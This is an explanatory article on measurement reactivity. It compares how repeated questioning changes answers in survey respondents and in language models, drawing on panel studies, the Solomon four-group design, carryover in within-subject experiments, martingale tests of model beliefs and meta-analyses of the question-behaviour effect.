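# Measurement reactivity when beliefs are elicited repeatedly from people and models

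## What it means for a question to change its answer

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring something changes it or changes how it is reported. Survey researchers have worried about this since at least 1940, because many of their studies ask the same people the same question more than once. Researchers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way and face a related problem. In both cases, the change may be caused by elicitation, which means asking a person or a model to state a belief, attitude or preference and recording the reply.

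Suppose a woman takes a web survey that opens with the question of whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. She picks "legal in most cases". After some twenty questions on particular reasons for abortion and on penalties for illegal ones, she sees the opening question again, word for word, and picks "illegal in most cases". Suppose a researcher also puts the question to a chatbot in the first turn of a conversation, discusses abortion law with it for eight turns, repeats the question in turn 10 and gets the same switch. Both respondents have changed their stance, meaning the position they report, whether or not a stable belief lies behind it. The two answers don't show why either respondent switched.

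Perhaps the woman changed her mind. The questions in between may have described reasons for abortion that she had never considered, and if she still holds the new view next month, the survey has in effect persuaded her. But her view may also have stayed the same while her answer changed. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, shows how hard it is to tell these apart. A question can make people notice that their attitudes or conduct depart from what their peers think proper. Some then bring the attitude into line, while others keep it and give a more respectable answer next time, and the recorded data look identical. Respondents may also change their answers to avoid questions. If they learn in a first interview that having a job leads to many questions about it, they may say in the next one that they are out of work, and the survey then records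 a job loss that never happened.

Questions can also change what people do, and a later answer may then accurately report the changed behaviour. Clinton (2001), in *Panel Bias from Attrition and Conditioning*, studied a commercial panel whose members took a survey every week, and suggested that people who expect more surveys might follow the news more closely and so know more about politics than they otherwise would. When asking about a behaviour changes that same behaviour, researchers call it a question-behaviour effect. For example, asking people whether they will vote can lead a few more of them to vote. The effect is generally small.

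A person's answer can also change when nothing has happened to her, because people's answers vary a great deal. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives figures for Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980. One question was whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a mistake. About half gave the same answer both times, counting "middle" and "unsure" as answers, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance. Thirteen percent of the sample switched sides: 8 percent toward cooperation and 5 percent away from it. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish random variation from real changes of opinion, but panels with three and five rounds of interviews suggest that almost all of this movement is random.

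An unchanged answer is not much safer to take at face value. A respondent might change her mind between the two questions but remember her first answer and repeat it, either to look consistent or to get the survey over with. Her second answer would then measure her memory of the first. Rettig's dissertation on survey response treats such memory effects as a source of bias in repeated measurement. They make an opinion look more settled than it is, and they can hide a change that a researcher is trying to detect. Whole samples can mislead in a similar way. Clinton points out that a panel whose answers match those of the general population may be free of bias, or it may have two biases that cancel, one from people dropping out and one from repeated interviews.

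### An old worry

The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* credits the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Marjorie Fiske with the first systematic account, in 1938, of the panel method, in which researchers repeatedly interview the same sample of people in their ordinary surroundings. In *"Panel" Studies*, Lazarsfeld (1940) noted that repeated interviews can affect respondents' opinions and behaviour, and distinguished issues that already concerned a respondent from the rest. Struminskaya and Bosnjak, in *Panel Conditioning*, trace the modern concern back to this remark. They define panel conditioning as the learning effects of taking part in a survey, which make people's answers differ from the ones they would have given as first-time participants. This definition is awkward because nobody can observe the answer that an experienced respondent would have given as a newcomer.

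Experimenters ran into the same difficulty with the pretest, the measurement they take before a treatment for later comparison. In a 1963 handbook chapter on educational research, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley listed "testing" among the things that experimenters can mistake for a treatment's effect. People new to intelligence tests gain as much as three to five points on average at the second sitting, even without being told what they got wrong. In a trial of a weight-loss therapy, the initial weigh-in may be enough to start people dieting. Campbell and Stanley called a measurement reactive when it acts as a stimulus to change rather than a passive record. They also warned that scores can change without any stimulus. If a test correlates only 0.5 with its own repetition, pupils selected for scoring three points below average will, on average, score only 1.5 points below it next time,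 even without help.

A control group that takes both tests but skips the treatment makes the same practice gains as the treated group, so subtracting its change from the treated group's removes them. But the pretest may still have altered how people respond to the treatment. Pupils who have just filled in a questionnaire about prejudice may watch a film on the subject with that questionnaire in mind, and the film's measured effect may then hold only for people who have filled one in. Campbell and Stanley's solution was a post-only design, which drops the pretest, uses random assignment to make the groups comparable, and measures once at the end.

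### Stored and constructed attitudes

How a question might disturb an attitude depends on what attitude, if any, the person held before being asked. According to Zaller and Feldman, opinion researchers conventionally assume that people hold reasonably well-formed attitudes, which surveys passively record. Answering would then be a kind of retrieval. But people's answers are often unstable when they are asked the same question again, and the political scientist Philip Converse drew a bleak conclusion from this instability in 1964.

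Converse analyzed interviews with the same American voters at three points over four years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance. If people were gradually changing their minds, their answers in the second interview should have predicted those in the third better than their answers in the first did, but the first predicted the third just as well. Converse argued that only one plausible mixture of people would produce this result, with one group holding perfectly stable opinions and the rest answering at random because they had no opinion. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should handle housing and electric power, where the group with real opinions made up less than a fifth of the electorate. The model fitted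 other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed their minds. Researchers describe the people who answer at random as having non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen and others replied that nearly everyone does have a stable "true attitude", and that answers change because of measurement error, chiefly the difficulty of mapping an attitude onto a vaguely worded question. Zaller and Feldman thought neither position explained enough. Converse later proposed that attitudes are more or less "crystallized", but he gave no way to measure crystallization apart from the stability it was meant to explain. Measurement error makes up half or more of the variance in typical attitude questions, and nobody had said what it consists of.

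They propose instead that most people have no ready-made position at the level of detail a survey demands, only a store of "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other. The theory assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, that they answer by averaging over whichever ones are salient at that moment, and that salience is partly chance, with recently used considerations somewhat more likely to come up. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government services in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

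Zaller and Feldman illustrate the consequence with a person 80 percent of whose considerations favour the liberal side. If she answers from a single consideration drawn at random, she gives the liberal answer 80 percent of the time. She will therefore give the same answer in two interviews only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), even if what she thinks has not changed. If she draws three considerations and goes with the majority, the figure rises to about 81 percent. The theory therefore accommodates Converse's random-looking data without assuming that the respondents have no thoughts about the issue.

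The evidence that people are more likely to change their answers when they hold reasons on both sides of an issue comes mainly from a two-wave telephone study. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) reports interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of the same people in June. Half the sample said what had been on their minds just after answering each policy question, while the other half discussed the question's key phrases before answering. Among those who discussed the question first, about 40 percent gave reasons on both sides of an issue within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, people whose remarks in both interviews all favored one side repeated their policy answer 87 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the issue. For people whose remarks were evenly split, the figure was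 50 to 59 percent, though those groups had only seven to eleven members each. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether people would repeat their answers.

This evidence calls for caution because remarks that people make just after answering may justify the answer rather than show what produced it, and coders disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of the material. One prediction also failed. If unstable answers come from hasty searches of memory, making people think first should make their answers more stable. Among the less politically aware, it seems to have made them less stable. On job guarantees, the correlation between the May and June answers was 0.68 for those who answered straight away and 0.45 for those who had to stop and think. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since only the first group had an explicit way to say they had no interest in the issue, and many of the least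 interested took it. Zaller and Feldman also point to experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which asking people for their reasons made their stated attitudes less reliable. If the same thing happened here, the extra questions caused measurement reactivity by pushing people toward reasons they could put into words and away from the feelings they would otherwise have answered from.

If people already hold a position, merely asking about it should not change it. A change would require new information or an argument somewhere in the questionnaire, and it should last. Otherwise, reactivity should mostly affect what people report, as they learn which answers look bad or lead to more questions. Converse's model adds a large group of people who have no attitude beforehand, and a first interview might prompt them to form one. If people instead construct their answers when asked, almost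 any question can have some effect on the next answer, because it makes certain considerations easier to recall. The effect should be largest among people with mixed feelings, its direction should depend on the content of the earlier questions, and it should fade as other things come to mind. Re-interviewing a few hundred people like the woman in the abortion survey a month later would help to decide between these two views. A lasting shift would suggest persuasion, while a drift back would suggest that the questionnaire had only changed which considerations came to mind most easily.

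Both accounts could be right about different people. Zaller and Feldman allow that some people, such as political activists, have considerations so consistent that they behave exactly as if they had a stored attitude. People can probably also store an answer they constructed in one interview and retrieve it in the next.

### How a model differs from a person

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. This picking is called sampling, and because of it the same model can give different answers to the same question even when the preceding text is identical.

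A model's context is the text it works from. In a chat, this includes any instructions from the developer, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. When the researcher repeats the abortion question in turn 10, the context therefore includes the model's answer from turn 1. An ordinary chat does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers fixed by training, so turn 1 can affect turn 10 only through the context. (Some chatbots keep notes on a user between conversations, but the model receives these as text in its context too.) The weights loosely correspond to a person's stored attitudes, and the context to the considerations that are salient when the person answers. The parallel is imperfect because a person's memory of an earlier answer fades or gets distorted, while the model's earlier answer stays in the context word for word.

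Random variation is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. A model that puts 80 percent of its probability on "legal in most cases" is like Zaller and Feldman's 80 percent liberal, and two independent draws will disagree about a third of the time. A researcher can open a hundred fresh conversations and count the answers, or read the probabilities directly where the developer exposes them, instead of inferring the variation from a couple of interviews months apart. Stable answers can be just as uninformative, because if the software always picks the most probable word, a model that leans 51 to 49 will normally look as firm as one that leans 99 to 1.

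The larger difference is that a researcher can reset or copy a model but not a person. With a model, the researcher can therefore collect what Struminskaya and Bosnjak treat as unobservable, the answer the respondent would have given without the earlier questions. The researcher can run one conversation with the question in turn 1 and another without it, ask it in turn 10 of both, and repeat the pair as often as the budget allows. For a clean comparison, the researcher has to generate turns 2 through 9 of the second conversation afresh, because deleting turn 1 from a finished transcript leaves eight replies that the model wrote with turn 1 in its context.

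Suppose the model's probability of answering "illegal in most cases" rises from 10 percent to 60 percent over the conversation. Comparing copies of the model with and without the earlier question can show how much of the rise depends on that question, but not whether the model now treats the matter differently wherever it comes up or has only changed its answer to this one question. Halpern-Manners describes the same ambiguity between belief and report in people. Resolving it takes evidence other than the answer itself, such as what the model does in a task where the belief should matter.

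## A formal account of carryover

A post-only design avoids the influence of a pretest, but it can't show how large that influence would have been. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that can. The researcher randomly divides people into four groups and gives two of them a pretest. One pretested group and one unpretested group then receive the treatment, and all four take the final test. Suppose the average final scores, on a 100-point attitude scale, look like this (the numbers are invented):

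| | Treated | Control | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretested | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Not pretested | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Effect of the pretest | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The control column shows carryover, the influence of an earlier question, answer or treatment on a later measurement, in its simplest form. Nobody in that column received the treatment, so the pretest alone must have added the 5 points. A researcher who ran only the top row would remove those 5 points by subtracting 55 from 62, but would find a treatment effect of 7 instead of the 10 found in people who never saw the pretest. The pretest added 5 points in the control group but only 2 in the treated group, and this difference of 3 is an interaction between pretest and treatment. Perhaps the pretest had already prompted some of the thoughts that the treatment would otherwise have prompted.

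Whether 7 or 10 is the right answer depends on the purpose. Campbell and Stanley point out that pupils take tests all the time, so a teaching method's effect on tested pupils may be what a school wants to know. For a film or an advertisement, the effect without a questionnaire matters more. The average of the two rows, 8.5, describes neither situation.

Detecting interactions also takes large samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, about 36 people per group are enough to detect the 10-point effect four times out of five. Detecting the 3-point interaction with the same reliability requires about 780 per group, or more than 3,000 people in all.

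This may be partly why the evidence on real interactions is so thin. Solomon found that a pretest made spelling training less effective, but most of the early studies that Campbell and Stanley reviewed found no interaction. In *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) found only ten four-group studies of behaviour outside the laboratory that met their criteria. The most striking result came from a Norwegian trial that trained students to teach their peers about sex. It compared condom use at most recent intercourse among students who were already sexually active when the trial began. Six months later, among those who had filled in an 80-item questionnaire beforehand, 70 percent of the trained group and 51 percent of the control group had used a condom. Without the questionnaire, the figures were 43 and 52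 percent. At face value, the training worked only for students who had answered the questions first. But one of the four cells held just 49 people, and after a year the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant. In a trial that encouraged Cherokee women to attend cervical screening, the raw figures show a smaller effect among women whom researchers had interviewed first. The programme raised their attendance by 6 points, compared with 13 points among the rest, but the gap between these effects is only slightly larger than its standard error.

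Without the unpretested groups, researchers have to rely on assumptions. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) considers a study with a yes-or-no outcome in which everyone answers an earlier question. From the data alone, the treatment effect for people who were not asked that question could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points, since in principle the question could have reversed every later answer. Such extremes are implausible, but excluding them requires an assumption. Moving the question to after the treatment doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, researchers in Kenya studied whether a candidate's speech about land appealed more to people who felt insecure about their own land. Asking about insecurity first might make everyone think about land before the speech, while asking afterwards might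 record insecurity that the speech had caused. The researchers therefore randomized whether the question came before or after the speech.

### Two rounds with the same people

Many experimenters want repeated measurements for precision. In a within-subject experiment, a kind of repeated-measures design, each respondent goes through both conditions in random order. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what such an experiment estimates when the first round affects the second.

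In their model, an answer in the first round is the person's baseline, plus the treatment effect if the treatment comes first. An answer in the second round has a third component, carryover, which may differ according to which condition came first. The invented numbers above can serve again. Suppose that answering once adds 5 points to the next answer, that the treatment is worth 7 points rather than 10 to someone who has already answered, and that its own effect wears off completely between rounds. The averages are then:

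| Order | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, then control | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 + 5 = 55 |
| Control, then treatment | 50 | 50 + 10 + 2 = 62 |

Average carryover is 5 points after treatment and 2 points after control. In the model, the 3 points the treatment loses are treated as reduced carryover. Liu and Zhang define the carryover gap, δ, as average carryover after control minus average carryover after treatment, which here is 2 − 5 = −3. The average treatment effect is τ. The difference in the first round is 60 − 50 = 10, which equals τ. The difference in the second round is 62 − 55 = 7, which equals τ + δ. Pooling the two rounds averages these estimates and gives τ + δ/2, or 8.5.

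Pooling therefore gives the right answer only when δ is zero. This is a weaker condition than having no carryover, because carryover that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the first round had added 5 points in both orders, for example, the second round would also have shown a difference of 10.

Pooling is attractive because it compares people with themselves, which removes the stable differences between them. Liu and Zhang reanalyze an experiment by Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston, in which 453 respondents rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. On a three-point scale, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.29 in the first round, with a standard error of 0.070. The pooled estimate was almost the same, 0.28, but its standard error was 0.033. A first-round comparison would need more than four times as many respondents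 to be that precise.

Failing to find a carryover gap is weak grounds for pooling the two rounds, because the usual test for carryover is noisier than the pooled treatment estimate. The test subtracts the first-round treatment effect from the second-round effect, which is equivalent to adding up each person's two answers and comparing the totals between the two orders (112 against 115 in the example). If a respondent favours generous spending in both rounds, the test counts that preference twice, whereas it adds little noise to the pooled estimate, which uses the difference between her two answers.

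The test is weak as a result. In the welfare experiment, a gap would have to be 1.71 times the size of a treatment effect to be equally likely to be detected. With 80 percent power, the smallest detectable treatment effect is 0.20 scale points and the smallest detectable gap is 0.34. Yet the gap is normally smaller than the treatment effect, because carryover is usually much weaker than the treatment. Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from all the second answers in one of the two orders, which created a gap as large as a respectable treatment effect, and the test still found no significant gap. A sample large enough to reveal a plausible gap would also be large enough to measure the treatment effect from the first round alone, so the researcher would not need to pool the rounds.

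Testing first also makes the final confidence interval less reliable. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. Using the variances from the welfare experiment, Liu and Zhang find that the two-step procedure's interval contains it in 92.4 percent of studies when there is no gap and in only 43.3 percent when the gap is 0.19 points. The test detects a gap of that size only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the researcher reports a narrow interval centered on the pooled estimate, which the gap has biased by about 0.095, nearly three of its standard errors.

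Even when δ is zero, coverage falls short because of selection. The test wrongly rejects pooling in about one study in twenty, and the researcher then uses the first-round estimate. These errors tend to occur when that estimate is far from the truth, so its ordinary interval is too narrow in those studies. If δ isn't zero, a larger sample doesn't fix pooling, because the pooled interval shrinks around τ + δ/2 rather than τ. The two-step procedure regains its intended coverage only once the sample is large enough for the test to reject pooling almost every time.

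Liu and Zhang recommend arguing from the substance of the study that the gap should be small, then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. At the usual 5 percent level, a significant pooled estimate stops being significant when the gap reaches 2 × (1 − 1.96/t) times the estimate, where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For t = 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimate. Across eight papers with significant pooled results, this threshold averaged 1.17 times the pooled estimate, while the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times. This is good evidence that the effects have the right sign but much weaker evidence about their size, because a gap of 0.35 times the estimate would still bias it by about a sixth, and other researchers have found somewhat smaller effects in repeated-measures experiments than in post-only ones.

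### What an ideal respondent would do

The comparison so far has been between groups, but Bayesian probability theory also gives a standard for a single respondent who changes her degree of belief only in response to evidence. Suppose she is 70 percent confident that a bill will pass and is about to see a poll of legislators. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the poll will raise her confidence to 90 percent. If it doesn't, her confidence must fall to 40 percent, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If she expected the poll to raise her confidence on average, she should have been more confident already. Her present belief therefore equals the expected value of her future belief, given what she knows now, a condition called the martingale property.

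An ideal reasoner who is 70 percent confident that a bill will pass normally learns nothing about the legislators from being asked about it, so her confidence should stay at 70 percent. But a question can contain information, and hearing it twice may suggest that the questioner doubted the first answer. Real people, like Zaller and Feldman's teacher, also haven't thought everything through in advance, so a question can bring to mind a reason that an ideal reasoner would already have counted.

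*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property to test language models. In one example, the researchers gave a model 50 outcomes of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence, adding each generated outcome to the context for the next. The generated outcomes contain no new information about the coin, so although the prediction may change within a single continuation, its average over many continuations should stay the same. Falck and colleagues call a shift in this average an "introspective hallucination", because the model has changed its prediction merely by querying itself.

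In the coin experiments, models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 mostly passed when they added 25 outcomes, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures became more common when they added 100. Most models also failed with draws from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in their context in a Bayesian way. Their evidence from long sequences is the weakest, as they recognize, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, 63 percent of 100-step sequences will contain at least one. Accumulated errors are a less plausible explanation for the failures on short sequences. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, defends a looser Bayesian account. Models change their predictions when the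 same examples appear in a different order, which an exact Bayesian would not do, and Awada attributes this to how they encode position in the text. Their predictions can still come close to a Bayesian's on average.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested value questions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1, and the study checked whether the current belief predicted the next change. It should not, but high beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On the value questions the average slope was about 0.10, so a belief of 0.9 moved up by about 0.08 more per step than a belief of 0.1. Random scoring errors can't explain this result, because they would push the slope below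 zero. The models became more committed to their starting positions as they reasoned, even though nobody had asked them the question a second time.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, came closer to repeated questioning by instructing small models to write a string of answers to one multiple-choice question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers suggest that the settled probabilities reveal a coherent belief that the model can't reach immediately. There is some reason to doubt this, because on a test of common sense, answers from these strings were right 50 percent of the time, against 78 percent when the model answered directly. Accuracy returned to 78 percent when the string began with five answers drawn in separate conversations. So the settled probabilities can be less accurate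 than the model's direct answers, and the unusual instruction may have caused some of the shift.

### Stickiness and drift

The martingale test compares only averages, so a model can pass it even when its first answer strongly affects its second. Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.7. When asked again, it answers yes with probability 0.85 if its first answer was yes and 0.35 if its first answer was no. Over many conversations, the share of yes among second answers is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, the same as among first answers.

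The individual answers, however, are much too stable. The model switches from yes to no in 0.7 × 0.15 = 10.5 percent of conversations and from no to yes in 0.3 × 0.35 = 10.5 percent, so its answer changes 21 percent of the time. The natural comparison is a memoryless redraw, in which the second answer is drawn afresh from the model's own answer distribution, ignoring the first. The answer would then change 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. Stickiness is this excess tendency to repeat an answer, and drift is a change in the average. Either can occur without the other:

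| Second answer | Yes after a yes | Yes after a no | Yes overall | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless redraw | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 42% |
| Sticky, no drift | 0.85 | 0.35 | 70% | 21% |
| Drift, not sticky | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% | 46% |
| Sticky, with drift | 0.95 | 0.55 | 83% | 20% |

Answers change at almost the same rate in the second and fourth rows, but the average moves by 13 points in one and not at all in the other. An evaluator therefore needs both the overall share of yes answers and the separate figures after each first answer. How sticky real models are is a separate empirical question.

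The sticky model without drift behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner that wrongly treats its own answers as observations. Suppose it starts with counts of 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no, and adds one to the matching count after each answer. The share of yes is then 1.7/2, or 0.85, after a first yes and 0.7/2, or 0.35, after a first no. A conversation that opens with ten yeses reaches 0.97, while others move toward no, and the average across conversations stays at 0.70. Such a model would pass the martingale test indefinitely. An ideal respondent would not update this way, because she would know that an answer picked at random from her own uncertainty is not evidence about the world.

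Stickiness matters even when the average does not change, because it can reduce the measured effect of a treatment. The same model can be described as repeating its first answer half the time and drawing afresh the other half. Suppose an argument between the two questions lowers the probability of a yes in a fresh draw from 0.7 to 0.5. When the question is asked only after the argument, 50 percent of the answers are yes. When it is also asked beforehand, 60 percent are yes, halfway between 50 and the original 70. Both control groups in a four-group experiment would show 70 percent, so comparing them would not reveal that the earlier question had cut the measured effect of the argument from 20 points to 10.

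## How being asked changes later behaviour

When a person's second response is an action, researchers can often check it against official records instead of relying on the person's own account. In experiments on the question-behaviour effect, researchers usually ask one group whether they will do something, such as vote or give blood, while a control group gets an unrelated question or none. They then count how many people in each group do it. This is a post-only design in which the question is the treatment.

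### The founding experiments

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the first of these experiments in 1980. In one, he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent predicted that they would. When they were later asked to do it, 31 percent agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction. People had overestimated their generosity, but predicting it had also made them more generous, so Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that predictions also reduced undesirable behaviour. Of the people who made predictions, 40 percent later behaved that way, compared with 68 percent of those who did not make them.

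In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) tested whether asking this question raises turnout. On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, they phoned students in dormitories at Ohio State University who had registered to vote there. The callers asked everyone about the polling place and its opening hours, then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to also ask if the student expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked said yes. Excluding four students who said they had voted elsewhere, 86.7 percent of those asked for a prediction voted, compared with 61.5 percent of those who were not.

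That gap of 25 points comes from a sample of 56 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 47 points. After a standard correction for small samples, the gap no longer reaches the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a nonsignificant gap of roughly 10 points. The callers also asked everyone who expected to vote for their most important reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of making a prediction from the effect of giving a reason.

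In 1993 the marketing researchers Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported a similar effect on purchases. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) describes how asking people whether they intended to buy a personal computer affected later purchases, most strongly among those with no experience of computers. This could mislead a company that uses customer surveys to forecast sales, because the survey may raise sales only among the people who answer it. Morwitz and colleagues also suggested that repeated questions make attitudes more extreme, which would make keen buyers more likely to buy and reluctant ones less likely. Later work by Morwitz and Gavan Fitzsimons did not support this.

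### Voting again, with more voters

*Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) repeated the voting experiment with a larger group that was more representative of the American electorate. Callers phoned registered voters in a New England town of about 50,000 people during the two days before a presidential primary in March 2000, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave their most important reason for voting, and a third did both. The control group answered only two demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

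Asking people about voting can do little to change whether they vote if they always or never do, so the researchers looked separately at people with middling voting records over the previous five general elections. They found no effect in that group either. The result doesn't quite prove that the original finding was a fluke, because a primary is less prominent than a presidential election and perhaps fewer people feel that they ought to vote in one. But the later evidence on voting is also weak. Across eight tests, Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.16.

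Public accounts have presented the effect with more confidence. *Getting people to vote*, a blog post, reported the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that asking people whether they intend to vote raises turnout substantially. An update to the post described a paper by Dustin Cho that found no significant relationship. UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) introduced the effect through the example of voting and described the changes in behaviour as consistent.

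### Why the estimates differ

Five reviews have pooled experiments on many kinds of behaviour, and their average effects range from 0.06 to 0.28 standard deviations. Spangenberg and colleagues reported the largest, a correlation of 0.137, which Wilding and colleagues convert to 0.28 standard deviations. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) covered only published experiments. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) included only randomised trials on health, and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated it with trials published up to July 2018.

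| Review | What it pooled | Tests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | Published and unpublished experiments on any behaviour | 104 | 0.28 |
| Wood and colleagues | Published experiments with questions about intentions or predictions | 116 | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues | Experiments with a wider range of questions, including past behaviour | 94 | 0.14 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | Randomised trials on health | 33 | 0.09 |
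| Miles and colleagues | The same trials plus ten newer ones | 43 | 0.06 |

Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 for health behaviours, about three times what Rodrigues and colleagues found in randomised health trials, so stubborn health habits are not the only reason for the lower figures. The two reviews selected their studies differently, and Wood and colleagues included only studies that used one of the recognised names for the effect, which favours experiments by people who were looking for it. About two-thirds of their tests used students, who showed an average effect of 0.31, compared with 0.12 for non-students. Effects averaged 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 in the field. Most laboratory studies measured the behaviour immediately after the question, with an experimenter nearby, so participants may have felt some pressure to do what they had just said they would.

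Study quality explains part of the difference too. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 in the 27 tests with a low risk of bias and 0.20 in the other 67. The estimate also depends on whom the researchers count. If a clinic mails a questionnaire about screening, the people who return it are probably the more conscientious ones, many of whom would have attended anyway. Comparing only these people with the control group would then overstate the questionnaire's effect. In the seven studies that could be analysed both ways, the average effect was 0.42 when researchers counted only people who had completed the questions and 0.08 when they counted everyone in the group, whether or not they had answered.

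Publication bias may also inflate these estimates. Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many such studies are missing and adds estimated results for them. Adding 18 studies lowers Wood and colleagues' estimate from 0.24 to 0.15, and adding 20 lowers Wilding and colleagues' from 0.14 to 0.08. These corrections are rough, because small studies may also find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer contact with the participants.

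Preregistered trials are better evidence because researchers commit publicly to a plan before starting, which makes a null result harder to hide or reshape. Miles and colleagues found six, with an average effect of −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), while the other 37 trials averaged 0.09. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The six trials also contain more than half of the review's 104,388 participants, including 39,538 people in a Scottish trial on bowel cancer screening. The overall average is still 0.06 because the review pooled the trials on the assumption that the true effect varies between them, which gives small trials more weight than their share of participants.

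Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent, though they acknowledge that publication bias might account for it. The average of 0.07 among trials with a low risk of bias supports their view, as does the variety of the six preregistered trials, which cover behaviours as different as organ donation and student drinking. Questions may affect some of these behaviours and not others. Still, the preregistered trials deserve more weight than the rest, and they suggest that the average effect of a health questionnaire is closer to zero than to 0.1.

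Some of the remaining effect may come from what researchers sent along with the questions. Rodrigues and colleagues compare three large trials on blood donation. In the one that raised donations, researchers also sent thank-you notes and reminders to complete the questionnaire, and 82 percent of recipients returned it. In the other two, researchers sent no reminders, between half and two-thirds of recipients returned the questionnaire, and donations did not rise. The extra letters may have worked by getting more people to answer, or just by keeping blood donation in people's minds. Even a questionnaire sent on its own can act as a reminder, since one about screening reminds people that screening exists. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to use questionnaires to change behaviour should first show that they work better than plain reminders.

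### How big is 0.06?

Suppose 1,000 people receive a questionnaire about a health check that 500 of them would have attended anyway. With an effect of 0.06, about 525 attend. If only 100 would have attended anyway, the questionnaire adds about 10. For a behaviour like weekly exercise, we could compare random pairs of people, one who got the questionnaire and one who didn't. The person who got it would exercise more in about 517 of 1,000 pairs, compared with 500 if it had no effect. An effect of 0.24 would raise attendance at the health check from 500 to about 600. The first voting experiment implies an effect of nearly 0.8.

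Whatever its true size, the average effect seems to extend beyond what people report to what they do. In Miles and colleagues' review, it was 0.06 both in trials that used objective measures, such as attendance records, and in trials that relied on people's own accounts. If questions changed only the reports, we would expect no effect on the objective measures.

An extra 25 people in 1,000 would be worth having in a national screening programme, where the questionnaire costs little, but McCambridge (2015), in *From question-behaviour effects in trials to the social psychology of research participation*, argues that even a small effect can distort a trial's conclusions about some other treatment. Giving the control group the same questionnaire does not always help, because the questionnaire can interact with the treatment, as a pretest can. For example, if a questionnaire about drinking alarms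 people in the control group into cutting down, the trial may understate the treatment's effect.

### What might cause the effect

Morwitz and Fitzsimons favour an explanation based on attitude accessibility, in which a question about a behaviour brings the person's attitude toward it to mind and makes her more likely to act on that attitude. The effect should therefore depend on what she already thinks. In one of their experiments, general questions about buying candy bars made people more likely to choose brands they liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked.

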